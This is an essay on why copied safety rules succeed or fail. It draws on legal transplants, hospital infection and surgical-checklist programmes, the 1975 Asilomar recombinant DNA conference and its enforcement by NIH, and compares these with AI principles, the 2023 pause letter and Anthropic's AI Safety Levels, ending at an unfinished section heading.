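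In *Legal Irritants* (1998), Gunther Teubner considered a European directive that required British courts to judge consumer contracts by "good faith", an idea central to German law but distrusted by English judges. He expected the phrase to disturb British law and push it in a new direction, because British businesses dealt with one another differently from German ones. He thought "transplant" was the wrong image for copied law, since a body either accepts or rejects a transplant.

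Something similar happened in Japan, where American ideas about directors' duties provoked a long argument over whom directors serve. Koichi Kusano, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that Japanese managers and employees defended their company as if it were a feudal domain. When the government issued guidelines on takeovers in 2005, its experts borrowed heavily from the law of Delaware, where many American companies are registered. But they told boards to protect "corporate value", a term vague enough to mean the interests of shareholders alone or those of employees as well.

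Part of this dispute is about what counts as success. Watson was mainly interested in whether a rule is adopted and lasts, and Legrand in whether it keeps its meaning. Someone who copies a safety rule wants it to reduce the same harm, which it can do even if its meaning has shifted. Teubner's view is the most useful for this purpose, since it implies that a rule's effects in one place are a weak guide to its effects in another until somebody has measured them there.

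### How an empty copy survives

Isomorphic mimicry, the idea behind the example of the little-used Solomon Islands courthouse, helps explain why a copy that does nothing might stay in place for years, which none of these theories does. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock drew the idea from biology and sociology. Biologists use "mimicry" for cases where a harmless animal gains protection by resembling a dangerous one, as a harmless snake does when it has the colouring of a venomous species. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike ("isomorphic") because they answer to the same funders and regulators, copy one another when unsure what to do, and hire people with the same training.

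In *Building State Capability* (2017), Andrews and colleagues explain why copied institutions can persist even when they don't work. Donors reward a country for passing a procurement law, for example, because they can confirm that from a distance but can't easily see whether officials follow it. A minister who tries a local approach instead of a copied one takes the blame if it fails. Junior officials learn to complete the paperwork and carry on as before. None of these people gains much by pointing out that the institution doesn't work.

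Andrews and colleagues also describe "premature load bearing", in which reformers give a new institution its full task before it has the staff or authority to do it. Officials then evade the rules, and evasion becomes normal. They propose starting instead from a problem that local people recognise, trying small changes, checking the results and adjusting.

Organizations in rich countries also copy the form of a rule without its function. Toshiba was a leader in Japanese governance reform, with nomination and compensation committees from 2000 and three outside directors from 2001. In 2015 it emerged that top executives had directed fraudulent accounting for years. Toyota performed steadily while refusing to appoint outside directors, although it reversed that policy after a crisis over cars that accelerated unintentionally. Toshiba's committees did not stop the fraud, but two companies are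 too few to show whether outside directors help.

A copied law can look empty when it is only slow to take effect. In 1985, Japan's duty of loyalty would have looked like pure mimicry. *Long Legal Transplants* (McGinty, 2022) describes Japan's reform of directors' pay as a single transplant stretching over twenty years. The derivative suit was in the code for more than four decades before a lower fee made it affordable. Because the suit was already there, legislators could revive it with one amendment instead of designing it from nothing. When a copied rule goes unused, it therefore helps to ask which part is missing and whether anyone can supply it.

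### Michigan's infection programme in England

Hospitals offer closer evidence about safety rules, because infections and deaths are easier to measure than the quality of a country's courts. Patients in intensive care often need a central line, a tube into a large vein, and bacteria that enter along it can cause a fatal bloodstream infection. In the mid-2000s, more than 100 intensive-care units in Michigan joined the Keystone project, which promoted five practices: washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, preferring a vein below the collarbone, and removing lines patients no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of line use.

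Keystone had no control group, but later studies suggest that much of its effect was real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Keystone hospitals than in 364 others nearby, although the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals that copied the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend.

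England's copy, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units. The first group of adult units began at 3.7 infections per 1,000 days. By the end, the rate across 215 adult units was 1.48, which was 60 per cent lower and almost exactly Michigan's final figure. However, the units joined in four successive groups, and those still waiting improved as fast as those already taking part. Each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell just as quickly. The evaluators could not confidently credit the programme with any of the improvement.

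To find out why, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one unit credited the programme with transforming their care. In five they thought it had strengthened work already under way, and in 11 they attributed little to it. The medical content was largely the same as Michigan's, but the organisation around it was not:

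| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who led it | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Meetings | Workshops for the whole state every six months, lasting up to two days | Two training events for each group, lasting a day or less |
| Contact in between | Continuous teleconferences | Teleconferences stopped after poor attendance |
| Who reported infections | Infection-control staff independent of the unit, at the organisers' request | Each unit chose its own method |
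| How new the practices were | New to the units as a checklist | National policy since 2007 |

An earlier analysis of Keystone had proposed that it worked by creating a close community of units, which came to see infections as a problem they could solve and used shared data to put pressure on one another. Keystone's organisers relied mostly on persuasion but sometimes threatened laggards with sanctions. The English units hardly met after training, so staff knew little about what other units were doing and most assumed their own practice was normal. Only three of the 17 units displayed their infection rates where staff could see them. Only eight understood that someone should go through the checklist while a doctor was inserting the line, and two consistently did so.

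Data persuaded people only when they trusted it. Some units dismissed high infection rates as bad data. Others took low rates as proof that they needed no change, though they had not always counted carefully enough to know. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* also notes that units had varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections. Doctors and officials responded in 2011 by founding a programme to build a standard national surveillance system.

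In the unit that changed most, staff were shocked by their high infection rate. A young consultant, the senior grade of hospital doctor in England, asked experienced nurses to watch each line insertion and interrupt if anyone broke the rules. The consultants accepted the same checks to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. Infections in the unit fell to zero. In another unit, a junior doctor described putting in lines with only a pair of gloves, because the consultant did it that way and arguing would have made the day miserable.

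Some of this evidence may instead reflect earlier government pressure on English hospitals to reduce infections. That pressure had lasted for years and included mandatory reporting of some infections and, from 2006, new powers of inspection. Many staff resented these measures and saw Matching Michigan as one more order from above, but the measures may have produced much of the improvement that the waiting units were already making. If so, England had its own way of reducing infections before it copied Michigan's, and many units had little left to fix when the programme arrived. Somebody had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on one unit's file about the programme and written "Exceeding Michigan".

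Dixon-Woods and colleagues acknowledge that the waiting units were not true controls because they had already been exposed to the programme's ideas, so the evaluation may have underestimated its effect. Nobody observed the Michigan units at the time, so the explanation of why Keystone worked is a theory formed afterwards. Julian Bion, who co-wrote the ethnography, was also Matching Michigan's senior clinical lead, which might have made the study kinder to the programme, although its findings are unflattering.

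### The surgical checklist in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers compared 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent. The share of patients who received all six basic safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 per cent.

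Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after adoption in 101 hospitals, using records of more than 200,000 operations:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
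| Eight hospitals, 2009: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the most likely reason was that many teams had not really used the checklist. He did not believe the hospitals' reports of almost perfect compliance. A nurse can tick every box after the operation, and three months is a short time to change how surgeons and nurses talk to one another. Ontario's patients also had a much lower risk of death to begin with, so the checklist could prevent fewer deaths.

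These are fair explanations for a smaller effect, but the original estimate still failed as a forecast. Ontario's results were compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, a range that excludes the near-halving seen in 2009. The first study had no comparison group either, so other changes in those eight hospitals may have contributed to their improvement.

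Other copies of the checklist did better. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reported a trial in which two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist to one surgical specialty after another, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped teams adapt the checklist and practise using it. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes and colleagues, 2017) found that deaths after surgery in those hospitals fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent between 2010 and 2013, while deaths in the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent.

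### Why some copies worked

How closely a copy followed the original wording does not explain whether it succeeded. Countries that were unreceptive to borrowed laws had statutes about as protective as those of other countries, and English hospital units received much the same instructions as units in Michigan. South Carolina's hospitals and Japan's legal drafters in the 1890s both changed what they had borrowed.

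A better explanation is that the successful copies gave someone local a reason and the means to enforce the rule. Japanese shareholders could afford to sue once the fee fell. Nurses in the transformed English unit could stop a doctor because the consultants had told them to and accepted being stopped themselves. In the 11 units that changed little, even the people responsible for the programme often doubted it was needed.

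The organisers' choice of measure also mattered. Ontario made hospitals publish how often they used the checklist, a figure that a hospital can raise by ticking boxes. Michigan asked independent staff to count infections, and that count can fall only if care improves or someone miscounts. Both schemes relied on hospitals' wish to keep up with their peers, the same pressure that produces isomorphic mimicry. In Michigan, that pressure pushed hospitals to reduce infections, which was the programme's aim.

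Compulsion alone distinguishes successful copies from unsuccessful ones less clearly. Urbach and colleagues detected little effect from Ontario's reporting requirement, but England's earlier targets and inspections may have prevented many infections before Matching Michigan began. A copy can also have little effect because the problem was already shrinking, as in some English units, so a weak result does not necessarily mean that its designers left something out.

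The South Carolina hospitals that volunteered may have been better run than their neighbours and might have improved without a checklist. The Norwegian trial is less open to this objection because its specialties started in random order, but it involved only two hospitals. So there is good evidence that a copied safety routine can work, but weaker evidence about how often it will work when the people who must follow it did not ask for it.

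## The 1975 Asilomar conference and the AI declarations modelled on it

In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to draft safety rules for recombinant DNA research. Biologists had stopped certain experiments the summer before and wanted to agree on how to restart them. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) calls the conference a touchstone that people invoke whenever a powerful new technology arrives. In 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar to agree on principles of their own, and in 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause, much as the biologists had.

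### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that Berg's group planned to find out whether the bacterium *Escherichia coli* would take up the virus's genes. *E. coli* grows quickly and easily, but it also lives in the human gut. Microbiologists worried that altered bacteria might infect people, and Berg called off the experiment. Many early researchers in the field had trained as biochemists and never learned the routines microbiologists use to avoid infecting themselves.

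The work soon became easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that cuts DNA into pieces that rejoin readily, even when they come from different organisms. Another participant remarked that they could now put together any DNA they wanted. The organisers set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards, and those who were still there agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy asked Berg for help, and he gathered a small group for one day in April 1974.

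In July the group published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The group asked only for careful thought about a third, much larger set of experiments, which put other animal DNA into bacteria.

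The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. So that the pause could end, they asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research of this kind, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

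No American law backed the pause. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments, and some of the people who ran them had signed the letter. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, the first to splice genes into bacteria in this way, both signed it, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. At least one supplier of the cutting enzymes told buyers, in a notice packed with the product, not to use it for these experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments.

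### Matching the laboratory to the risk

Peterson counts 153 participants at Asilomar: 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The biologists argued fiercely. Some feared that if they called any experiment hazardous, the pause would become a permanent ban. Others expected governments to ban the research if scientists looked careless. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, heckled, saying that nobody could even measure the risks.

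Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by their estimated risk and setting stricter precautions for the riskier ones. Participants no longer had to vote for or against the whole field. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four grades:

| Risk | Example | Laboratory | Bacteria and carrier DNA |
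|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | No special requirement |
| Low | Combining DNA from species that do not ordinarily swap genes | Restricted access; no sucking liquids up by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Existing kinds, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Copying unstudied DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves; air pressure that draws air inwards | Kinds that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
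| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested kinds that grow only in the laboratory |

A biologist who wanted to copy a random stretch of monkey DNA in *E. coli* would need a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria, because the DNA might contain a hidden virus that could infect people. The restrictions could ease once the biologist knew exactly what the stretch contained.

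The weakened bacteria were largely the idea of Sydney Brenner, a biologist at Britain's Medical Research Council. A bacterium that dies outside the laboratory gives some protection even when staff fail to use gloves and cabinets properly. Berg and colleagues expected such organisms to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but they told researchers to test them rigorously before relying on them. Participants also agreed to put off a few kinds of experiment, including work with toxin genes and with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

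Watson's objection was fair. Berg and colleagues conceded that estimating risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and said their assignments were interim and would move up or down with experience. The assignments reflected their ignorance as much as the danger, so unstudied DNA needed stricter precautions than the same DNA would need later.

Fear of outside control helped the participants agree. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that courts could hold scientists liable for harm and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Alex Capron, who also attended, remembers the lawyers warning that less sympathetic people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead.

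### The funder takes over

The Asilomar statement was only advice. The day after the conference, a new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, held its first meeting to turn that advice into rules. Its first full draft that summer was weaker than many scientists wanted. Berg and others criticised it, 48 biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened the rules in December. NIH issued its Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

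The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, for example, researchers had to use bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The Guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned many others a combination of physical and biological levels.

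NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone. The rules applied to its own laboratories and "those of its grantees and contractors" (NIH, 1976). But NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so a university that ignored the rules could lose money it badly needed. Other federal funders, including the National Science Foundation, adopted the same rules.

A case decided on appeal in 1982 shows how NIH could punish researchers through their grants. In 1979, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles asked its committee on human research for permission to treat patients with sickle cell disease by inserting genes into their cells. By the summer of 1980 the committee had still not decided, and the professor experimented on patients in Israel and Italy instead. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which the professor had left out of the plans shown to officials in both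 countries. NIH investigated, attached conditions to all the professor's grants and withheld $162,283 from one of them. The federal health department's Grant Appeals Board upheld the penalty in GAB Decision 340 (1982).

The professor had paid for the experiments abroad with money from sources other than NIH, though NIH had supported the early stages. The grant that NIH cut was for research on mice, and its application proposed neither human experiments nor recombinant DNA. By then the Guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research sponsored by any institution that received NIH support for such work, so a researcher who broke them in one project could lose funding for another. However, NIH announced the penalty about 18 months after the experiments, and the penalty could not help the patients if the treatment had harmed them.

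NIH relied on others to find most breaches of its Guidelines. Each university had an institutional biosafety committee, which reviewed proposed experiments and monitored the work. Under the rules of November 1980, these committees had nearly all the responsibility for monitoring, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a 1981 study for Congress. NIH had six people working full-time on the Guidelines, and more than 1,000 others across the country, mostly committee members and researchers, spent some of their time on them.

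From December 1978, each committee had to include at least two members from outside the university to represent the surrounding community. But *Biotechnology* (1987), by the congressional auditor GAO, reported that people with backgrounds in genetic engineering dominated the committees. These members understood the experiments, but many would have had to judge colleagues' projects while running similar ones themselves.

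NIH had a conflict of interest, because its mission was to promote biomedical research. In June 1980 its director said publicly that NIH must avoid the role of regulator. The Office of Technology Assessment thought another agency might be better suited to overseeing the Guidelines.

### Congress, Cambridge and the companies

The Guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to make sure that everyone followed them. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills and heard more than 100 witnesses. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an account by Talbot, an NIH official. Members disagreed about what the law should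 contain, and scientists lobbied to leave the subject to NIH.

Some cities and states acted without Congress. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board of seven residents, among them a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977, so rules that had been a condition of funding became law in Cambridge. Princeton, Berkeley, New York State and several other places also made the Guidelines mandatory.

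Elsewhere, companies could choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines. In January 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance, which let companies register experiments, and promised to protect their trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered biosafety committees. Companies also asked NIH for permission to grow engineered bacteria in batches of more than ten litres, including bacteria that made human insulin and growth hormone, although no law required them to.

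The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules. This is only weak evidence that companies followed them, since NIH had no right to enter factories and its advisory committee had lacked expertise in large-scale fermentation. Federal workplace researchers had visited several manufacturers, but they went to gather facts about risks to workers.

Companies did have reasons to comply. They could be sued if their organisms hurt anyone, and Congress might still have passed a law. Peterson adds that the health secretary, Joseph Califano, told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the Guidelines. That would have given drug companies a very strong incentive. But the Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1981 that the agency had published no official policy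 on genetically engineered products, so it is uncertain how much the threat influenced companies.

Britain gave its rules firmer legal backing. Its Health and Safety Commission could enforce them in companies, universities and government laboratories, and a national advisory group classified experiments one by one. Most other western European governments eventually followed the British standards.

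### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH published proposals to relax the rules, held hearings and sent a revised version to more than 2,500 people, along with a document that explained each change and why NIH had rejected other suggestions. The new Guidelines of December 1978 lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones.

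They also created a procedure for further changes, which anyone could propose. NIH would publish each proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public, and a named official would make the final decision and publish it. Over the next few years NIH revised the rules about every three months. By 1981, researchers could do an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of experiments at the lowest containment levels.

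The rules were loosened after new evidence emerged, and the reasons were recorded, as one would hope with a safety code. Most of the experts who judged the evidence came from a profession that wanted more freedom, but outsiders could see what the experts had relied on and object.

Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant organisms without demonstrating any actual hazard. This does not prove that the rules worked, because if the danger was as small as the Falmouth experts believed, there would have been few accidents even under much weaker rules. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on restrictions and get them enforced, but it is little evidence of how well such restrictions would control a technology that turned out to be dangerous.

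Peer pressure in a small field sustained the pause for less than two years. In universities, NIH enforced the rules that followed mainly through its control of research money, and local committees monitored compliance on its behalf. The threat of legislation gave scientists a reason to accept both the pause and the rules.

### The AI principles of 2017 and the pause letter of 2023

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers and others to Asilomar. The organisers published the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. The principles cover research, ethics and long-term risks. They include cooperation between teams that develop AI, to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict safety and control measures for systems that can improve or copy themselves.

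The organisers of the AI conference borrowed the 1975 meeting's location, its name and its idea that the people building a technology should agree on its limits. Unlike the 1975 scientists, they did not specify which experiments to stop or what precautions each kind of work needed. A visitor to a biology laboratory in 1976 could see whether anyone was pipetting by mouth, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI company is cooperating enough with its rivals.

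There was also no agency to develop the principles into rules. The California legislature endorsed them in 2018, in a resolution that placed no duties on developers. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed them, but signing required nothing further of them, and nobody could penalise a signatory who ignored the principles.

The open letter of March 2023 was much closer to the biologists' letter of 1974. Published by the Future of Life Institute, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter called on governments to enforce the pause if developers would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, according to the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and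 Contemporary AI Controversies*.

The letter's definition of what should stop was hard to apply. "More powerful than GPT-4" could refer to the computing power used in training or to what a model could do, and developers often cannot predict a model's abilities before training ends. OpenAI also kept the details of GPT-4's training secret, citing competition and safety, so outsiders lacked the figures they needed for a comparison. By contrast, a biologist in 1974 knew before starting whether an experiment would put a virus's genes into a bacterium. A biologist who broke the pause would probably have had to reveal the breach to publish the results.

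| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | AI principles, 2017 | AI pause letter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Put off two types of experiment, then follow graded precautions | Follow 23 broad principles | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Duration | Until experts had assessed the hazards or found safeguards | No limit | At least six months |
| Main source of money | One public funder, which could withhold it | Mostly companies and investors | Mostly companies and investors |
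| Body that took over | NIH and its advisory committee | None | None |
| Outcome | A pause that everyone observed, then binding conditions on grants | Signatures and a state resolution | No leading developer paused |

The third row probably matters most. Most of the biologists worked at universities and depended on the same funder, while competing companies with their own money were developing the most powerful AI systems. Each company had reason to fear that a rival would use the six-month pause to get ahead. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company later that year. The White House commitments of July 2023 included testing models but not pausing. The letter may have added to the pressure for such promises, though its influence is hard to separate from the general alarm about chatbots.

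Biology had also attracted commercial interest, though few people knew it. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in 1974. Berg found out a few weeks before the conference and was horrified. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. Peterson reports that some commentators think the Asilomar approach could still work where a field is truly new, few scientists are involved and nobody yet has a commercial interest. By 2023 AI met none of these conditions.

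### Principles without a profession

The 2017 principles were an early example of a crowded genre. By 2019 at least 84 groups had published high-level principles for AI, according to Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many of these lists resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, which tell doctors to respect patients' choices, do good, avoid harm and treat people fairly. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers had copied the principles without four things that help them work in medicine:

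- Shared aims. Doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first, while AI developers mainly answer to employers and shareholders, whose interests can conflict with those of users.
- Professional history and norms. Doctors have had centuries to work out what good conduct means in particular situations, and AI developers come from many disciplines with no common tradition.
- Tested methods. Hospitals have ethics committees, review procedures and case histories that help staff apply a principle to a patient. AI developers had few proven ways to turn "fairness" into a design decision.
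- Accountability. A doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise or face a lawsuit for malpractice. AI developers need no licence and faced few comparable penalties.

Mittelstadt also warned that broad agreement on principles can hide deep disagreement, because people can endorse "fairness" while meaning different things by it. His recommendations included licensing developers of high-risk systems and paying more attention to how organisations behave, rather than treating ethics as a matter for individual engineers.

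Elizabeth Seger replied in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepted that principles are a poor starting point for detailed design rules, but argued that they are also useful for influencing the culture in which developers work. A widely accepted principle can change what researchers regard as normal or embarrassing, even if nobody enforces it. The pause of 1974 gives this argument some support, since biologists kept to it under little more than the pressure of their colleagues' opinion. But they knew one another and had promised to avoid specific experiments. Most of the AI principles are so general that it is much harder to embarrass someone for breaking them.

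In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether an ethics code changes engineers' decisions. They gave 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical problem, to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, and others did not. The researchers found no evidence that the code affected participants' answers.

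The experiment measured only what people said they would do, shortly after seeing a code that carried no penalty in the study. A code may have more effect when a company trains its staff in it for years or dismisses those who break it. With 168 participants, the researchers could also have missed a small effect. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that publishing a code is enough, and the Ontario hospitals provide similar evidence from real work. Mittelstadt's argument also fits the history of Asilomar. The NIH Guidelines specified methods, committees to apply them and a penalty, while the AI principles had none of these.

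### The quarrel over 1975

People disagree about whether Asilomar was worth copying. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, told the 2025 anniversary meeting that people remember the conference in three competing ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of good research, or as an elitist and self-serving attempt to avoid regulation.

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, came close to the third view that same year, arguing that the conference secured scientists' autonomy and created distrust. The record supports his claim about autonomy. The organisers restricted the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside whether anyone should do the research at all. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come, and they turned down the junior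 colleague suggested as a substitute. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that nobody at Asilomar had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical consequences. *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025), a hostile account of both meetings, repeats his complaint. Biological weapons were also off the agenda, although members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme.

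Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. Peterson considers Asilomar an adequate model for assessing new risks that nobody has experience of, but not for deciding whether society should develop a technology. Roy Curtiss, a biologist who attended, remembers it as unusual because scientists were judging their own work and its effect on society. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan thinks a meeting of experts was appropriate then, when so few people could do the work, but no longer believes that researchers alone should decide. Berg suggested that early caution may have helped the technology succeed.

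Later events weaken the charge that scientists simply escaped oversight. NIH opened its meetings to the public, added lawyers and ethicists to its advisory committee and accepted outsiders on local committees. The Cambridge board is a rough test of whether ordinary people would have decided differently, and it accepted the scientists' rules with small additions. But its members were considering safety, so we can infer little from their decision about the wider questions Sinsheimer had raised.

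The claim about distrust is harder to assess. European governments later restricted genetically modified food and crops, but Peterson observes that in the 1970s only Britain debated recombinant DNA at similar length to the United States. If distrust came mainly from the way scientists handled that debate, it should have been strongest in those two countries. Food scares, patents and suspicion of large companies could also have contributed.

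### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents spent four days at Asilomar to mark the anniversary. Campos and the other organisers tried to answer the old criticisms by inviting social scientists, artists, activists, members of Indigenous communities and 60 younger researchers. The participants discussed biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and how the public should take part in decisions.

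Because there were so many subjects, the participants wrote separate "entreaties" instead of a single statement. They published 27, each of which needed the support of about 30 participants. The most detailed one proposes ways to govern the use of AI in biology. Another recommends that scientists draw red lines around experiments whose risks far outweigh their benefits. Others are much vaguer. For example, two on the use of genetic engineering in conservation set out the arguments on each side and express hope for a compromise.

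Despite the wider guest list, participants did not discuss the genetic engineering of human embryos, according to Cobb, who took part. Cobb also reports that they said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though the organisers had explicitly raised that subject. Bossu cites another participant who thought the main topic was how to overcome public distrust of biotechnology, with safety and ethics second.

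The entreaties are not binding, and they depend on funders, governments and other scientists to adopt them. The meeting also coincided with deep cuts to American research funding. NIH could enforce its Guidelines in the 1970s because most of the laboratories concerned needed its money. A public funder loses some of that power when it pays for less of the research or when private companies pay for more.

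## Laboratory biosafety levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Laboratories that handle infectious organisms grade their precautions much as the Asilomar scientists did, on a scale of four biosafety levels. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scale in 2023 and has since made eight revisions to the policy that contains them. It no longer uses the levels to plan for more capable models, only to describe safeguards it already has in place.

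### What a biosafety level is

The levels come from a manual that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH publish jointly, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, or BMBL for short. Since the first edition in 1984, its two principles have been containment and risk assessment. Containment means protecting staff and the outside world from an organism through a combination of working practices, safety equipment and features of the building. Each level is one such combination:

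| Level | Kind of organism | Example | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand washing; no eating or drinking at the bench |
| 2 | Causes disease, but of moderate hazard | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that may create a fine spray |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled | Tuberculosis bacteria | Safety cabinets for all work with open cultures; air that flows inwards |
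| 4 | Often fatal, usually with no vaccine or treatment | Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply; an isolated building or zone |

A laboratory chooses a level by assessing the risk of the particular work, which depends mostly on the organism but also on what staff do with it. Hospital staff who examine a patient's sample for tuberculosis without creating a spray can generally work at level 2, while staff who grow the bacteria need level 3. The manual's fifth edition also has a section of summaries for known agents, so a laboratory rarely has to assess the risk without guidance.

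Potts, a biosafety official, calls the levels "performance-based guidelines" in a presentation on the manual's sixth edition. Potts also notes that CDC and NIH revise the manual as needed, with no ongoing review. They completed the fifth edition in 2009 and started the sixth in mid-2015. By comparison, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### Who enforces the levels

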